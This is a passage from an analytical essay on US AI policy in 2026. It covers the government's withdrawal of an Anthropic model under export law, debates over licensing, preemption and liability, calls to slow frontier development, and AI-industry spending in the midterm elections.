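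Biden's 2023 order had required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. It did not let anyone withdraw a model, so the executives' comparison is fair with regard to the order. Mike Masnick had predicted trouble a month earlier in his Techdirt article *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026).

Andreessen responded with a long satirical post, according to Coinlive, which relied on another outlet. The post contained two mock speeches, one blaming regulators for strangling start-ups in their garages and the other looking forward to a vast new compliance industry. He made fun of regulation in general without saying whether he thought this use of it was wrong.

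Verdon has argued that Anthropic would have avoided trouble with the government if it had had equally strong rivals, but in June the government restricted Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks of each other. Having a second strong company gave customers an alternative but did not restrain the government. Verdon could answer that only models on people's own computers are beyond the government's reach, and export controls indeed don't work well on a file that anyone can already download.

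Sacks, by contrast, defended the controls. He argued that Anthropic could hardly complain, because it had itself said that Mythos was dangerous and needed regulation. That is a good point about Anthropic's consistency, though Anthropic had asked for a regulatory process and instead received a letter. His defense is also hard to reconcile with his later attack on a "DMV for AI", which he warned would create long queues of models waiting for approval. GPT-5.6 had just spent 13 days in such a queue, in limited release at the government's request, and nobody outside the government could read the rules.

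### Whether the lack of a statute left room for ad hoc power

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration, after years of complaints about licensing regimes, had created "the worst version of one". The administration had no agreed threshold for what made a model too dangerous, acted after customers had come to depend on the product, and used export law for a purpose it was not designed for. If a government is bound to intervene once a model frightens it, blocking a statute only ensures that officials improvise the intervention. Khan adds that because the administration had dismissed the risks, it had not hired the experts who could judge them.

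The opposite view is that a statute would have made things worse. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, had warned in the spring that any point at which officials can stop a model "will inevitably become a tool of political power". A president who dislikes a company could refuse it a licence, and the company would find the refusal harder to fight than an irregular use of export law. The institute preferred voluntary tests by CAISI, which had been examining models from Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024.

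Anthropic's experience counts against that alternative. The company had let the government test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but this did not protect it. Developers gain much less from cooperating if officials can change their minds three days later.

Both sides overlook that a new AI statute would not have repealed the existing export-control law. Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully create a licensing system without authority from Congress, and expected courts to stop him if he tried. On 12 June he did not need one, because Congress had already passed the export-control law, and Anthropic complied the same evening and negotiated. To prevent another 12 June, Congress would have to not only authorise reviews but also say that officials can block a model only under the new procedure, with published criteria, written reasons, a deadline and an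 appeal to a judge.

Anthropic wants something close to this. In its June statement, the company supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process. Accelerationists who fear arbitrary power also have a reason to want the limits such a process would set, though they would have to accept the government's power to block models.

The threat of having to withdraw a model can make a voluntary review compulsory in practice, especially when the government is unpredictable. Suppose a day without a model that customers already use costs a company three times as much as a day's delay before launch. A 19-day withdrawal then does as much damage as a 57-day delay, so the company should accept a 30-day review if it removes a risk of withdrawal greater than 30/57, or about 53%. If the company fears a 200-day withdrawal, the threshold falls to 5%.

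The framework did not make the government more predictable. Officials reportedly finished it in early August but kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Andreessen's theory of "Baptists and bootleggers" predicts that big companies will benefit from regulation. Secret rules add to their advantage, because large laboratories can call the commerce secretary while start-ups have to guess what the rules are.

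### The September calls to slow down

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts about the dangers of AI. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the posts had 173 million views within about two weeks. Amodei then published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he argued that every leading company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it, and should improve its models more slowly. Elon Musk and Altman agreed the same week, and Altman added that by pacing he did not mean stopping.

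Trump dismissed the warnings, which Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, quotes him as blaming on "a lot of negative forces". He went on to call the fear of AI taking over the world a hoax and, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026), said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT". Three months earlier, his own administration had treated a model with weak safeguards as a threat to national security. He could argue that these positions are consistent because a hacking tool is a real danger and a machine takeover is not. But he was also asking the public to trust the president's judgement in place of rules, which is what had alarmed the industry in June.

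In a reply quoted in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Sacks said that frontier AI companies can slow down if they believe they are going too fast. He told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", and wrote that refusing to slow down until they got the regulations they favour would look like blackmail. Vice President JD Vance and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said much the same.

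Sacks is right that a company can act on its own beliefs, and its warnings would be more convincing if it did. But slowing down alone achieves little if rivals carry on. Sacks suggests that the leading companies agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. Agreements between rivals to hold back products risk breaking American competition law, so the companies may need the government's permission. A government that wanted them to regulate themselves could promise not to prosecute such an agreement, which would be a much smaller step than creating an agency.

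Not all of the industry wanted to slow down. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes a growing rift over regulation, while Altman was working with Anthropic and Google and calling for a compact with China. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reports that investors and founders at a San Francisco technology week were delighted with the White House's approach. This split is some evidence against a simple theory of regulatory capture, since the companies asking for rules included direct rivals, but it fits Andreessen's version, in which large firms want rules and small ones don't.

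Congress did not settle how to regulate AI. Basu lists proposals ranging from a ban on superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators, to a bill by the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Any substantial bill would also have had to survive Trump's veto. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence".

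### The backlash against safety advocates

Within days of Coxon's resignation, several accounts on X began attacking people who warn about AI. They called them doomers, tied them to the political left or to effective altruism, and accused them of working for OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism".

Johnston collected over 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including the claim that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Posts making each of the nine attacks increased sharply after the resignation. The most active accounts included Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Johnston concludes that people close to the industry did much to create and spread the story.

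The study is better evidence of who took part than of whether they coordinated. Johnston searched for the arguments, so he was certain to find accounts that made them, and people who read the same news often post on the same day. Some of the most active critics had no known ties to the industry, and a few were left-wingers who regard fear of AI as marketing. Johnston also concedes that well-funded groups promote the other side.

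The public mostly believed the warnings. In polls that Hashim and colleagues cite, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 60% wanted to slow down even if China got ahead. The second result is a problem for accelerationists who rely on the race with China to persuade people. But voters ranked AI only 22nd in importance among issues, so in September a politician could still ignore it.

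### Leading the Future and the midterm elections

Leading the Future tried to make sure that politicians would not be rewarded for regulating AI. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its main donors as Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together. The network funds both parties through separate groups. Brockman was paying for a campaign against strict rules in the same season that OpenAI's chief executive asked for federal ones.

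By 6 November, political committees that favoured regulation had reported $44.4 million of independent spending on candidates, compared with $27.9 million by committees on the industry's side. Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit behind one of the pro-regulation networks. These totals are provisional and leave out other costs. In South Carolina, for example, official records showed that Leading the Future's network spent $3.2 million on the Senate candidate Darline Graham, while TechCrunch put the figure at $4.8 million.

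Graham lost, as did the network's candidates in two competitive House races, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Most of the network's winners ran in safe seats. It finished with more than $20 million unspent, which it plans to use in 2028. Wiener, the author of SB 1047, won a seat in Congress with help from Anthropic's side.

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and party explains the results at least as well as a voter backlash against the AI industry does. Gage names twelve races, apart from the safe seats, that one or both networks tried to influence, and Republicans won only one of them, in Nebraska. The Democrats whom Public First backed won, while most of its Republicans lost. In one Florida district, the industry's candidate, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, beat the Republican whom the safety side had backed. Measuring the effect of the money would require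 comparing these candidates with similar members of their parties who received none.

The local votes on data centres are clearer because no candidates were involved. Voters in ten states voted against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures. They may have been thinking more about electricity bills, water or noise than about superintelligence, but the results still matter to accelerationists, who need data centres even more than they need light regulation.

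### Which positions the events strained

The events of 2026 weakened the case against AI-specific rules more than any other accelerationist argument. Its supporters were right that governments can use power over AI clumsily or to settle scores, and what happened in June was their best example yet. But they had assumed that without AI laws the government would leave companies alone. After Fable's return, Fortune (2026) wrote that the United States was still running "essentially a licensing regime", although Congress had never voted for one.

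Trump's officials also lost confidence in relying on existing criminal law ten days after putting that approach in an executive order. If they had trusted the threat of prison to keep hackers away from Fable, a gap in its safeguards would not have mattered so much. They may have panicked over a minor flaw, but a more capable model could have a serious one, and prosecutors cannot act on an attack until somebody has at least attempted it.

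The evidence for preemption is mixed. A single federal procedure looks more attractive after a summer in which companies did not know whom to ask for permission. But supporters of preemption had spent two years warning about the states, and the most drastic intervention came from the federal executive, which no preemption law would have restrained. Companies can at least read what California's SB 53 requires. The midterms also made a preemption law with few federal requirements harder to pass, since Democrats have little reason to give up state laws for nothing. The industry could still get one national standard in exchange for accepting real testing duties.

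Liability was the least relevant measure in June, because nobody had shown that Fable had harmed anyone. Under Buterin's approach, the model would have stayed on sale. That would have been better if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, but dangerous if Sacks was right. Liability fits the July attack on Hugging Face better, because the victim was identifiable and the agents belonged to a company that could afford to pay damages.
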